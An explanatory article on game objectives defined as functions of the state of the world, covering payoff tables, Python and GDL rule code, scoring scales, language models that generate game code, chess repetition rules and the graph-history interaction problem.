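# Game objectives written as functions of the state of the world, without reference to the player

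## What does it mean for an objective to be a function of the state of the world?

In game theory and decision theory, an objective is a rule that gives a number to each possible outcome of a game or decision, with higher numbers for better outcomes. It is a function of the state of the world if the same final state always gets the same number. In chess, for example, a win usually gets 1, a draw 0 and a loss -1. An arbiter who has the final position and the rulebook can normally work out White's number without knowing who played White, how that person thinks, or whether the result was a surprise.

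Some objectives depend on more than the final position. A chess teacher might promise a pupil a prize for doing better than the pupil expected. Two pupils could then reach the same checkmate, but only one might earn the prize, because they had different expectations.

### States, moves and players

A *state* is a description of the world, or of a game, complete enough to fix which moves are legal and what each can lead to. In chess, the state includes the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, and whether the kings and rooks have moved earlier, since that rules out castling. A *move*, or action, is something the player can choose in a given state, and a *transition* is the step to the next state. A chess move always leads to the same next state from a given state, but in backgammon, or for a robot on a wet floor, the same move can lead to several different states, and a full description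 has to include the probability of each. Neth explains in *Against Proxy Optimization* that "state" has another meaning in Leonard Savage's decision theory, where the decision-maker is uncertain about the state but cannot change it.

A *terminal state* is a state in which the game is over. A *history* is the whole sequence of states and moves so far. In *Game Theory*, Maschler, Solan and Zamir distinguish the board position in chess from the "game situation", the full sequence of positions from the start of the game, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position.

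In chess, White is a *role*, and the person or program that chooses White's moves is the *agent*. The agent's *policy*, which game theorists usually call a "strategy", is a rule that determines what it does in every situation, possibly at random with stated probabilities. Much of what game theorists prove about chess concerns only roles. Nobody knows whether White has a winning strategy, but Maschler and colleagues point out that if one exists, any person or program that follows it as White will win, even against the world champion.

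### Where a game's definition puts the payoffs

*Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004) defines a turn-by-turn game by four components: the players, the terminal histories (complete sequences of actions from the start of the game to an end), a function that determines who moves after each incomplete history, and each player's preferences over the terminal histories. A payoff function usually represents these preferences.

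His first example has a challenger who can enter a market or stay out. If the challenger enters, the incumbent either acquiesces or fights.

| How the game ends | Challenger's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenger stays out | 1 | 2 |
| Challenger enters, incumbent acquiesces | 2 | 1 |
| Challenger enters, incumbent fights | 0 | 0 |

Nothing in the table depends on how either side decides what to do. Osborne suggests that the challenger could be a firm facing a monopolist, a politician seeking the party leadership, or an animal competing for a mate.

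Osborne defines a strategy only after these components are in place. A strategy is a function that picks an available action after every history at which it is the player's turn to move. The players' strategies together, written *s*, determine a single terminal history, O(*s*), and player *i* receives the payoff u_i(O(*s*)). A strategy can therefore affect the payoff only through the history it produces.

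In another of Osborne's examples, player 1 opens with C or D. D ends the game and gives player 1 two points. After C, player 2 may choose E, and player 1 then picks G or H. Osborne's definition requires a strategy to specify G or H even if player 1 opens with D and never reaches that choice, so "D, then G" and "D, then H" are different strategies. Both produce the same terminal history and earn player 1 two points. Someone might still prefer the first, perhaps out of dislike for players who would have chosen H, which leaves both players with nothing. A payoff defined on terminal histories can't express that preference.

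A *terminal objective* is a fixed function that gives each terminal state a number for each role. Osborne attaches payoffs to histories, and a terminal objective is the special case of his definition in which all histories that end in the same state get the same payoff.

### What counts as success, and how well one expects to do

An objective is easy to confuse with a forecast of how well things will go. Suppose the incumbent in the entry game fights with probability *q*. A challenger that enters gets 0 with probability *q* and 2 otherwise, so its average payoff is 2(1 - *q*). That average is 2 if the incumbent never fights, 1 if it fights half the time, which is no better than staying out, and 0.5 if it fights three times in four.

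The *expected utility* is this average of the objective over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under a given policy. The *value* of a state is the expected utility from that state onwards, given a specified way of continuing play. The value of having entered the market fell from 2 to 0.5 as the incumbent became more aggressive, although the numbers in the table did not change.

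Weld (2016), in *Expecti-Max Search for Stochastic Games*, describes a utility function as a function from outcomes, or states of the world, to numbers, and gives the reason for using numbers: one can then take an expectation. The general formula appears in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. For a policy π and a reward function r over outcomes *o*, the expected reward is

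Σ ρ(*o* | π) · r(*o*),

where the sum runs over all outcomes and ρ(*o* | π) is the probability of outcome *o* when the agent follows π. The policy appears in the probabilities. It does not appear in r.

Confusing the two can greatly reduce the reward an agent earns. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an endless process with three states, where the aim is a high average reward per step. The common state gives no reward, and the agent is slow to leave it. It leads to an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1 per step and where the agent can stay or move on to the goal state. The goal state gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state.

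Let M, the reward at the goal, be 100, and let an attempt to leave the common state succeed one time in a hundred. An agent that always tries to move on then spends about 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal, for an average reward of 99/102, or roughly 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer, who knows that the intermediate state leads to the goal, changes its reward from -1 to 5. Under the altered objective, the agent stays in the intermediate state, because staying earns 5 per step and going round the circuit earns only about 1.03. Under the original objective, staying there earns -1 per step forever, the worst possible average.

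The designer was right that the intermediate state has high value, but was wrong to write that value into the objective. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing in even a little value has this effect in their example, provided M is large enough and the common state is slow enough to leave. They have no general theorem for more complex environments, but they argue informally that the same thing should happen where good states are hard to revisit and states that are promising but bad in themselves are easy to stay in.

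### The replacement test

An objective is *agent-independent* if it is a function of the outcome alone, so replacing the agent while keeping the outcome the same never changes its value. Otherwise, it is *agent-dependent*.

Suppose Anna and Ben each play White and win with the same checkmate. Before the game, Anna expected an average score of 0.8 and Ben expected -0.5. The ordinary chess objective gives both of them 1. The objective "result minus what the player expected" gives Anna 0.2 and Ben 1.5. It gives different scores for the same position, so it isn't a function of the state of the world.

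The test holds a single objective fixed while the agent's beliefs, skill and policy vary. Payoffs in game theory represent a player's preferences, so a new player with different tastes would have different payoffs, but that changes the objective. For example, a parent who plays White and tries to lose to a child has a different objective from a player who tries to win. Under the rules, the parent's defeat is still a loss for White.

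The replacement test can be applied only after deciding what counts as part of the outcome. Marklund and colleagues call a reward function *consequentialist* if it depends on the outcome and not on how it came about. They contrast this with *deontological* objectives, which evaluate the agent's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people. This distinction is close to the replacement test but not identical to it. For example, an objective that deducts a point for every pawn White gives up along the way fails the test if the outcome is only the final position, since it can give two agents different scores for the same position, but passes if the outcome is the whole history, since any agent that made those moves would lose the same points.

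Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, a paper that he revised in 2026, draws a similar line from the side of psychology and machine learning. He calls a reward signal *exogenous* if its definition does not depend on any feature of the agent, so that the same signal can apply uniformly to any agent. A signal is *endogenous* if its definition does depend on the agent's features. (His own candidate for an endogenous objective rewards an agent for doing better than it predicted, much as in Ben's case.)

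Gershman also notes that one can often turn an endogenous signal into an exogenous one by redrawing the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. His example is hunger. A berry might be worth 1 to a hungry animal and 0 to a full one. If the state contains only "berry eaten", the berry's value depends on which animal ate it. If the state also includes the contents of the animal's stomach, the value is the same for any animal in that state. According to Gershman, any model of the kind he studies can be rewritten as an ordinary decision problem with a larger state. He keeps the two levels separate partly to reduce computation, since an agent that has settled on a goal can then plan in a much smaller state space.

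If anything about the agent can go into the state, then any objective can be made to pass the test. Including hunger seems harmless, because hunger is a physical condition that eating changes predictably, like any other transition. Including the agent's expected utility under the policy it is about to choose is much more problematic, because a planner needs the state before it can work out a policy, and this state would already have to contain the result. It is sensible to fix the description of the state first, for reasons unrelated to the objective, and then apply the test.

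### Role, body and estimates

An objective can involve the agent in several ways, most of them harmless. Most commonly, it refers to the agent by role. "White has won" has the same value whoever plays White. The columns of the entry game also refer to roles, so the incumbent gets 2 when the challenger stays out, whether the incumbent is a monopolist or a party leader.

An objective can also involve the agent's body. A delivery robot might score a point for each parcel delivered and lose fifty if it ends up in the canal. The robot is then another object in the world, whose position and condition an observer could check. If its control program were replaced while the robot and the parcels stayed where they were, the score would not change. Treating the body as part of the world is a common convention in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards.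 A forum thread, *The definition of self*, quotes the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, who count a robot's motors and sensors, and an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs, as parts of the environment.

Separating the player from the world is an idealisation. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as separate from its environment, whereas an agent embedded in the world has to reason about itself as another physical thing. A robot's control program, for example, is stored in its memory, so if the description of the world includes the state of the memory chips, replacing the program changes the world. A coarser description that leaves out the chips is enough for objectives about chess or parcels.

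An objective fails the test if it depends on the agent's estimates or policy. For example, "Result minus what the player expected" depends on an estimate, and "Two points for ending the game at D, but only if you would have chosen G" depends on a policy. An observer with a full description of the outcome could not work out the score in either case.

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, divide objectives differently. In discussions of how to build systems that ignore the long-run effects of their actions, they distinguish objectives over states of the world, over the agent's own experience, and over the agent's output. An agent with an objective over states of the world has a reason to influence anything that affects those states. An agent with an objective over only its own experience might gather resources to run simulations of itself having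 that experience. The researchers hope that an agent with an objective over only its output, such as one that just tries to give the best answer, has no such reason to influence the world.

"Output" here means the output of the agent's code, treated as a mathematical function from inputs to outputs. It does not mean the electrical charges that store the answer in memory, because those are part of the physical world, and an objective over them would be another objective over world states.

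People in the same discussions pointed out that anyone can convert an objective over states into one over outputs, without changing the agent's behavior, by scoring each output by the expected utility of producing it. The distinction is therefore useful only if an output's score is not derived from the output's consequences, and it is hard to say precisely which scores that rules out.

The replacement test does not follow this division. As with hunger, an objective over experience passes exactly when the state includes the experience. An objective that scores one particular answer passes as long as the answer is part of the outcome, since any program that printed "7" would get the same score. An objective that scores a program's policy, the whole rule by which it turns questions into answers, fails because two programs can give the same answer to the one question somebody asked and different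 answers to all the others.

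## How are winning, losing and drawing written down?

A programmer needs two functions to encode a game's objective. One tests whether the game is over, and the other gives the final state a number for each role. Both can be short, and the complete rules of a simple game fit in about twenty lines.

### A game with stones

Two players take turns removing two or three stones from a pile. Whoever takes the last stone wins. If one stone remains, nobody can move, and the game is a draw.

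A state of this game consists of the number of stones in the pile and whose turn it is. The two roles are "first" and "second", after the order of play. In the programming language Python, the game looks like this:

```python
def other(role):
    return "second" if role == "first" else "first"

def legal(state):
    pile, turn = state
    return [k for k in (2, 3) if k <= pile]

def result(state, k):
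    pile, turn = state
    return (pile - k, other(turn))

def terminal(state):
    return legal(state) == []

def score(state, role):
    pile, turn = state
    if pile == 1:
        return 0
    return -1 if role == turn else 1
```

The function `legal` lists the moves, `result` gives the next state, `terminal` tests whether the game is over, and `score` is the terminal objective. Suppose the pile starts with seven stones and both players take three. One stone remains, so `legal` returns an empty list, and each player scores 0. Suppose instead that the first player takes two, the second takes three, and the first takes the last two. The final state is then an empty pile with the second player to move, and the first player scores 1 and the second scores -1.

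The state has to include whose turn it is, because an empty pile looks the same whoever emptied it. The turn passes after every move, so when the pile is empty, the player to move is the one who did not take the last stone. This is enough to compute `score`, so the program doesn't have to store earlier moves.

None of these functions contains advice about how to play. The first player can force a win from seven stones, but a planner has to work that out.

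Noughts and crosses needs a slightly longer program. Here the board is a string of nine characters, one for each square:

```python
LINES = [(0,1,2), (3,4,5), (6,7,8), (0,3,6),
         (1,4,7), (2,5,8), (0,4,8), (2,4,6)]

def other(role):
    return "O" if role == "X" else "X"

def line(board, mark):
    return any(all(board[i] == mark for i in l) for l in LINES)

def legal(state):
    board, turn = state
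    return [i for i in range(9) if board[i] == " "]

def result(state, i):
    board, turn = state
    return (board[:i] + turn + board[i+1:], other(turn))

def terminal(state):
    board, turn = state
    return line(board, "X") or line(board, "O") or " " not in board

def score(state, role):
    board, turn = state
    return line(board, role) - line(board, other(role))
```

Python treats "true" as 1 and "false" as 0 in arithmetic, so the last line of code gives 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 if neither player has completed a line. A completed line ends the game even if some squares are empty, so the terminal test can't just check whether any moves remain, as it did with the stones.

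### Checkmate and stalemate

Chess is closer to the stone game. A chess game ends when the player to move has no legal move. If an enemy piece is attacking that player's king, the position is checkmate and the player has lost. Otherwise, the position is stalemate and the game is a draw.

```python
def terminal(state):
    return legal(state) == []

def score(state, role):
    if not in_check(state):
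        return 0                              # stalemate
    return -1 if role == state.turn else 1    # checkmate
```

For example, suppose the black king is in the corner on a8, the white king is on c6, and it is Black's move. If White also has a queen on c7, the queen covers all three squares next to the black king but does not attack the king itself, so the position is stalemate. If the queen is on b7 instead, it attacks the king, and Black can't capture it because the white king protects it, so the position is checkmate. The function `legal` returns an empty list in both positions, and `in_check` distinguishes them.

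Most of the computation happens in `legal`. A chess move is legal only if it does not leave the mover's own king under attack, so the function must try every move the pieces could make and discard those that expose the king. Testing for checkmate therefore means looking one move ahead, but the answer still depends only on the current position.

The position includes facts that can't be seen on the board, such as whose turn it is, who can still castle, and whether a pawn can be captured *en passant*. The slides of *IJCAI09 Tutorial* (2009), a course on programs that can play many different games, record the file on which this special capture is possible, which is allowed only immediately after an enemy pawn advances two squares. An *en passant* capture is occasionally the only legal move, so two boards that look identical can differ in whether the game is over. These tests also leave out draws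 by repetition, which depend on earlier positions.

### The Game Description Language

In 2005, the AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence, started an annual competition in *general game playing*. The competing programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and have to play it without human help. The organisers needed one language for the rules of all the games, and they created the Game Description Language, or GDL. In GDL, a state is a set of facts, and the rules of the game are logical rules about those facts. Part of the stone game looks like this:

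```
role(first).
role(second).

legal(?r, take(?k)) <= true(control(?r)), true(pile(?n)),
                       minus(?n, ?k, ?m).
next(pile(?m))      <= does(?r, take(?k)), true(pile(?n)),
                       minus(?n, ?k, ?m).

terminal <= true(pile(0)).
terminal <= true(pile(1)).

goal(?r, 100) <= role(?r), true(pile(0)), not true(control(?r)).
goal(?r, 50)  <= role(?r), true(pile(1)).
goal(?r, 0)   <= role(?r), true(pile(0)), true(control(?r)).
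```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables, `<=` means "if", and `control` records whose turn it is. The relation `role` lists the seats in the game, `legal` gives the moves available to each role, `next` gives the facts that hold after a move, `terminal` gives the conditions that end the game, and `goal` gives each role a payoff between 0 and 100. The first `goal` rule, for example, gives a role 100 if the pile is empty and it is not that role's turn. GDL has no built-in arithmetic, so the complete description also lists facts such as `minus(7, 2, 5)`. It needs a few more lines for the initial pile, the change of turns and the waiting player's empty move.

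Thielscher's *The General Game Playing Description Language Is Universal* defines how to turn such a description into a game. To find the payoffs, one adds the facts about the current state to the rules and derives every `goal` statement that follows. To find the next state, one also adds the moves the players have just chosen and derives the `next` statements. Because the moves are not used to derive `goal`, a move can affect the payoffs only through its effect on the state.

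The rules also provide no way to refer to the program that occupies a role, since they have no variable for its name, search method or forecast of the result. In a competition, every program receives the same description and the name of its role, and two programs can swap roles without any change to the rules. Any objective written with `goal` therefore passes the replacement test.

The original language covered only games without chance or hidden information. Thielscher's extended version adds a role called `random`, which chooses among its legal moves with equal probability, and a relation `sees`, which determines what each role observes. One of his examples is the Monty Hall game, in which a candidate guesses which of three doors hides a car. The candidate gets 100 if the car is behind the chosen door and 0 otherwise. The candidate's opinion about where the car is does not appear in the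 rules.

Thielscher proves that the extended language can describe any finite game in extensive form, the standard turn-by-turn model in game theory. This includes games with unequal probabilities. For a coin that lands heads one time in three, the description gives `random` three moves, two of which lead to tails.

A further extension, GDL-III, lets rules refer to what a player knows, which is defined as whatever follows logically from everything the player has observed. Two programs that play the same role and have made the same moves and observations therefore count as knowing the same things, even if one of them has drawn the wrong conclusion.

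GDL is still used. For example, *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) uses it to test whether language models can correctly simulate a variety of games.

### Goals in planning languages

Researchers had used tests on states to define objectives long before GDL. STRIPS, a planning program that the Stanford Research Institute developed around 1970 for a mobile robot, represents a state as a set of facts and a goal as a condition that the final state has to satisfy, usually a list of facts. The Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which dates from 1998, uses the same idea. A delivery robot's goal might be:

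```
(:goal (and (at parcel1 depot) (at robot depot)))
```

Any state in which both facts are true counts as a success, regardless of the route the robot took and of everything else in that state. Such a goal divides states into successes and failures, so it can't place a draw between a win and a loss. (Later versions of PDDL add costs and preferences, which allow finer distinctions.)

The goal also doesn't mention a role, because the planner plans for only one agent. Thielscher points out that planning languages take a single agent's perspective even when the problem includes an adversary. Writing the stone game in this style would require two separate problems, one for each player. The first player's goal would be an empty pile with the second player to move. In GDL, the same three `goal` rules cover both players.

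### What the numbers mean

The Python programs score a win, a draw and a loss as 1, 0 and -1. The GDL description uses 100, 50 and 0, and chess tournaments usually use 1, 1/2 and 0. In a game without chance, where two players take turns and both can see everything, a perfect player would make the same choices under all of these scales. It would choose a move that leads to a win or, failing that, a draw, so only the order of the scores matters. Scores of 1000, 1 and 0 would lead to the same choices.

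This changes once a player has to weigh probabilities. Suppose White can either exchange pieces for a guaranteed draw or start an attack that wins with probability 0.4 and loses with probability 0.6.

| Scores for win, draw, loss | Certain draw | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1/2, 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1, 0, -1 | 0 | -0.2 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.2 |

White should take the draw under either of the first two scales but attack under the third, which football leagues use and some chess tournaments have tried.

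The relevant quantity is how far up the draw lies between a loss and a win:

(draw - loss) / (win - loss).

Suppose White can either take a certain draw or start an attack that will end in a win or a loss. If a win, a draw and a loss score 1, 1/2 and 0, White should attack whenever the probability of winning is above 1/2. The threshold is also 1/2 for scores of 100, 50 and 0, but it is 1/3 for scores of 3, 1 and 0. Adding the same number to all three scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the threshold unchanged. The first two scales therefore express the same objective, and the third expresses a different one.

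Under the 3, 1, 0 scale, the players' interests are also no longer exactly opposed, because they get three points between them if one wins but only two if they draw. A draw gives each player one point, while a game that cannot end in a draw gives two equally strong players an average of 1.5 points each, so both would prefer the riskier game.

The value given to a draw can matter even in chess, where the rules involve no chance, because real players can't see to the end of the game. Many programs use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which averages the results of many simulated games, so their choice of move can depend on that value.

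Such programs can also be sensitive to the scale of the scores, even when the preferences stay the same. One setting controls how much the search explores untested moves, and its common value assumes scores between 0 and 1. For scores between -1 and 1, the matching value is twice as large. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) used the common value with scores between -1 and 1. It also tested the doubled value, and the results against fixed opponents were the same.

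### Language models that write the rules

A language model can write these functions in place of a programmer. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had one translate a game's written rules into a Python program, which they call a *code world model*.

The team at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules in English and records of five games, and had it write functions for the legal moves, the next state, the player to move and the payoffs. The function for the player to move returns -4 when the game is over, so it also serves as the terminal test. The team automatically turned the recorded games into tests of the code. It sent any errors back to the model until the code passed every test or the model ran out of attempts. A Monte Carlo tree search then used the code to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations for each move.

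The tests covered ten games, including four invented for the study so that the model could not have seen them before. Five of the games had no hidden information. On 10,000 new steps of play, the code for these five was correct every time in four games and 99.93% of the time in backgammon.

The worst result was for the card game gin rummy, where accuracy on new steps stayed below 80% even after 500 calls to the model. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the scoring, though an ordinary function of the final cards, was hard to write down correctly because it has several stages, with special rules for leftover cards and for a player who ends the hand too early.

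They then played the system against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, with 100 matches in each seat. The system won all 200 games of both backgammon and a chess variant, but Gemini forfeited all of the backgammon games and 189 of the chess games by failing to make a legal move. The arena did not tell players which moves were legal, so these results mostly show the advantage of having a working `legal` function. Connect Four is better evidence of stronger play, since the system won all 200 games and only three were forfeits.

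The team also played the system against the same search method using the true rules. In backgammon, the system with the generated code lost 185 of 200 games, even though that code was correct on about 99.93% of sampled steps. This contradicts the team's description of the two as similarly good.

Aguilar Martín studied how a small error in the code can lose games. He took the same chess variant, in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general on a five-by-five board, and added a tiebreak. If both generals survive for 100 moves, counting each player's moves separately, the player with more pieces wins. Without the tiebreak, such a game would be a draw. The two versions differ only in the scores they give to certain final positions.

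The tiebreak decided about 2.5% of games between players who moved at random, but about half of the games between competent programs. The usual check on generated code uses random games, so a sample of 40 has about a 36% chance, (1 - 0.0253)^40, of including no game decided by the tiebreak.

In 20 runs, Aguilar Martín gave a small language model the rules without the tiebreak, along with random games played under the full rules. The model's code passed the check in nine runs, and in all nine, none of the sample games was decided by the tiebreak. He then had a search program using this code play against the same program using the full rules.

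| Rules used by the program | Average score (win 1, draw 1/2) |
| --- | --- |
| Generated code, tiebreak missing | 0.345 |
| Generated code, complete rules | 0.471 |
| Handwritten code, tiebreak missing | 0.404 |
| Handwritten code, complete rules | 0.495 |

The comparison between the handwritten programs is more reliable because they differ only in the tiebreak, and each score comes from 2,400 games. The generated code may contain other mistakes, which could explain its larger loss.

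In Aguilar Martín's tests, the language models translated the rules he gave them but did not infer the missing rule, even from extra examples that included games decided by that rule.

He designed the tiebreak to be rare in random play and important in good play, after trying six other rules that were not both. His experiment therefore shows that this kind of failure can happen, not that it is common. For noughts and crosses, he checked one generated program on all 5,478 positions that can arise in play, and every terminal test and payoff was correct. The program listed moves in 880 positions where the game was already over, because it only checked for empty squares. The Python program for noughts and crosses does the same. This is harmless as long as the planner first checks whether the game is over.

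Smaller models have more trouble. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a model with three billion parameters on 23 games and tested it on seven others. The tests included about five short scenarios for each game, such as a win or a draw at the turn limit. Training raised the average score on these scenarios from 8.5% to 14.4%, while the larger GPT-4o scored 33.8%. In one game, some programs written by a partly trained version of the model never marked the game as over.

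Both models date from 2024, and another language model wrote the scenarios, possibly with mistakes. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do. Still, failing to end the game is an example of an error that a planner can't correct, because a search that never reaches a terminal state has no score to use.

### When the player has to discover the objective

The planners in these experiments had some version of the win condition, but a game can also have a definite win condition that the player is not told. This is the case in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game has at least six levels, and a level ends when the player reaches its win condition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, select a cell or undo a move. The player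 gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that in FT09, one of the public games, small patterned tiles indicate which surrounding tiles should match a reference colour and which should differ from it. A programmer who knew this could write the win condition as a short test on the grid, but a player has to work it out by experimenting. Guessing is unlikely to be enough, because the designers ran random play for up to a million steps and required that it never complete any level after the introductory one.

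An objective can be independent of the player even if the player doesn't know what it is. In FT09, the same arrangements of tiles complete the level no matter who is playing. A player who wrongly believes the aim is to make all the tiles red will not complete the level by doing so.

Human testers could solve all the games, so players can work out the win conditions from play alone. ARC-AGI-3 players earn credit only for completed levels, and they earn less if they take more actions than a human baseline. Two players can therefore finish a level with the same grid but receive different scores.

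## What if the result depends on how the position was reached?

The chess functions in the last section distinguish checkmate from stalemate, but they would let two players move their knights back and forth forever. Real chess prevents this because some draws depend on earlier positions and moves. The same arrangement of pieces can therefore be a draw in one game but not in another.

### Repetition and lack of progress

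Under Article 9 of the International Chess Federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022), a player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or when both players have made 50 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. Even if nobody makes a claim, the game is drawn when the same position occurs for the fifth time, or after 75 such moves in a row by each player, unless the last of those moves gives checkmate.

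Suppose both players bring out a knight and then put it back: 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Ng1 Ng8. The starting position has now occurred twice. If they do the same again, it occurs for the third time after four moves each, and White can claim a draw. Black could have claimed one before playing the last Ng8, by writing the move down and telling the arbiter. If neither player claims and they keep repeating these moves, the game ends in a draw after eight moves each.

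Two positions count as the same only if the same player is to move, the same kinds of pieces stand on the same squares, and both players have the same possible moves. After 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.Rg1 Rg8 3.Rh1 Rh8, the board looks as it did after 1.Nf3 Nf6. However, both players have moved a rook and can no longer castle on that side, so this is a new position. A position also counts as new if a player has lost the chance to capture *en passant*.

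A player chooses whether to claim a draw, so a programmer can treat the claim as a move. The function `legal` would include "claim a draw" whenever the conditions hold, and a correct claim would lead to a terminal state that scores 0 for both players. Under FIDE's rules, a player can't withdraw a claim or change the written move. If the claim is wrong, the opponent gets two extra minutes, and the player has to make the written move.

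For perfect players, the right to claim has the same effect as an automatic draw. Suppose White is considering a move that would repeat the position for the third time, and playing on afterwards would be worth *v* to White. White gets 0 by claiming. If White makes the move without claiming, Black can either claim or play on, and will choose whichever is worse for White. The move is therefore worth

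max(0, min(0, *v*)) = 0,

whatever *v* is. The difference matters for real players, who may not notice the repetition or may misjudge the position.

### The cost of a longer state

These rules are functions of a larger state than the one a chess diagram shows. The standard fix is to add to the state whatever part of the past affects the rest of the game. The disadvantage is that a planner then has more states to consider.

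Some additions to the state multiply the number of possible states by at most a fixed factor. Each player can have castling rights on two sides, which gives at most 16 combinations. An *en passant* capture may be possible on one of eight files or on none, which gives nine possibilities. For the 50-move and 75-move rules, the state must include a count of moves by either player since the last capture or pawn move. The game ends when this count reaches 150, so it has 151 possible values.

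Storing a record of earlier positions can take much more memory. In Go, for example, the *super-ko* rule forbids any move that repeats an earlier position of the whole board (Kishimoto and Müller, 2004, *A General Solution to the Graph History Interaction Problem*). A player who sees only the current board therefore can't always tell which moves are legal.

Adding such a record to the state can greatly increase the number of states. Suppose a game has *n* positions, and play can start in any position and move directly to any other, but no position may occur twice. The state has to include the current position and, for each of the other *n* - 1 positions, whether it has already occurred. This gives *n* × 2^(*n* - 1) states.

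| Positions | States with a counter from 0 to 150 | States with a record of earlier positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,510 | 5,120 |
| 20 | 3,020 | 10,485,760 |
| 30 | 4,530 | 16,106,127,360 |

Chess needs a shorter record than this, because a capture or a pawn move makes it impossible to return to any earlier position. A program can erase the record whenever the counter returns to zero, so it never has to store more than 150 earlier positions. There are still far too many possible records to list.

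Repetition rules can also be more complicated than a draw or a ban. Wu, Hsu and Hsu (2006), in *The Graph-History Interaction Problem in Chinese Chess*, explain that a repeated cycle in that game can be a win, a loss or a draw. A count of repetitions is not enough to determine the result, which depends on the moves inside the cycle and up to 16 rules that a player might break.

### When a stored value is wrong

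Keeping the record of a single game is easy, but the history makes it harder for a program to reuse its search results. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, so most game programs store the value of each position they have searched in a *transposition table* and look it up if the position comes up again. If the table leaves out the history, a value that was correct for one path can be wrong for another, which is called the *graph-history interaction problem*.

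Kishimoto and Müller give an example with eight positions, A to H. The first player wins at G and loses at D. A repetition also counts as a loss for the first player, as it does in chess problems where one side has to force checkmate. The possible moves are:

```
First player to move:  A -> B or C    E -> G or H    F -> H
Opponent to move:      B -> D or E    C -> F         H -> E
```

A program might search this game as follows:

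1. It tries A, B, E, H. The opponent's only move from H goes back to E, which is a repetition, so the program stores H as a loss.
2. It returns to B and sees that the opponent can move to D, so it stores B as a loss.
3. It tries A, C, F, H. It finds H in the table as a loss, so it stores C as a loss too.
4. Both moves from A now seem to lose, so it labels A a loss.

In fact, A is a win. If the first player goes through C, play reaches H without passing through E. The opponent's move to E is then not a repetition, and the first player can move to G and win.

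Kishimoto and Müller found that such errors also occur in real games. They tested 200 checkers positions using two search methods. With one method, a program that ignored the problem appeared to solve 144, but 18 of its answers were wrong. A corrected program solved 143, all correctly. In Go, the uncorrected program always reached the right result on the positions it solved, but in two or three cases, depending on the method, its proof was wrong.

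A program can avoid the errors by storing a separate value for every path to a position. An earlier program for Go on a four-by-four board did this, and its searches became more than 1,000 times larger. Kishimoto and Müller use a method that needs less computation. Their program reuses a proof for any path if the proof involves no repetition. Otherwise, it stores the path along with the result. When it reaches the position by a new path, it replays the winning moves from the old proof to check that they still work, which is usually much faster than a new search.

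In Go, the correction increased the number of positions searched by 2.5% with one method and reduced it by 1.5% with the other. Taking the past into account can therefore add very little searching in practice, even when a complete list of states would be enormous. The guarantee covers only proven wins and losses, though, all of which the program has to keep in memory, and its estimates for unsolved positions can still be wrong. Müller (1998), in *The Graph History Interaction (GHI) Problem*, a web page he updated until 2009, says the method was instrumental in solving checkers.

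AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, uses a shorter summary of the past. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the input to its neural network as a stack of grids the size of the board. For chess, each of the last eight positions has 14 grids, 12 showing the pieces and two showing how often the position has occurred. Seven more grids give the player's colour, the total number of moves, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress.

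AlphaZero treats a third repetition and 50 moves without progress as automatic draws, so it never has to decide whether to claim a draw. Its network receives only the last eight positions, so a position from twenty moves ago could be about to recur without being among them. The search that chooses AlphaZero's moves uses the exact rules to determine when a simulated game is over, so the missing history can affect the network's estimates but not the scores of finished games.

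### Tasks that no reward on states can express

The same problem occurs outside games. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually receives a reward at each step and tries to maximise the total. Researchers call a reward *Markov* if it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. A terminal objective is a simple example, with a reward of zero until the game ends.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward. One of their examples amounts to asking a robot to play two notes, one high and one low, in either order. The state records only whether the robot is about to play the first note or the second.

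Let the reward for the first note be *p* if it is high and *q* if it is low, and let the reward for the second note be *x* if it is high and *y* if it is low. The robot's total reward is then:

| Notes | Acceptable? | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| high, low | yes | *p* + *y* |
| low, high | yes | *q* + *x* |
| high, high | no | *p* + *x* |
| low, low | no | *q* + *y* |

The two acceptable totals add up to *p* + *q* + *x* + *y*, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable sequences therefore can't both earn more than each of the unacceptable ones. Giving less weight to the second reward doesn't help, since that only changes the sizes of *x* and *y*.

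The problem disappears if the state also includes the first note, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 whenever the second note is different. Abel and colleagues deliberately kept the states fixed. They acknowledge that rewards could depend on history, but say this would raise the question of whether the states should change too. Their theorem limits rewards for a given description of the world, and a more detailed description can remove the limit in cases like this one.

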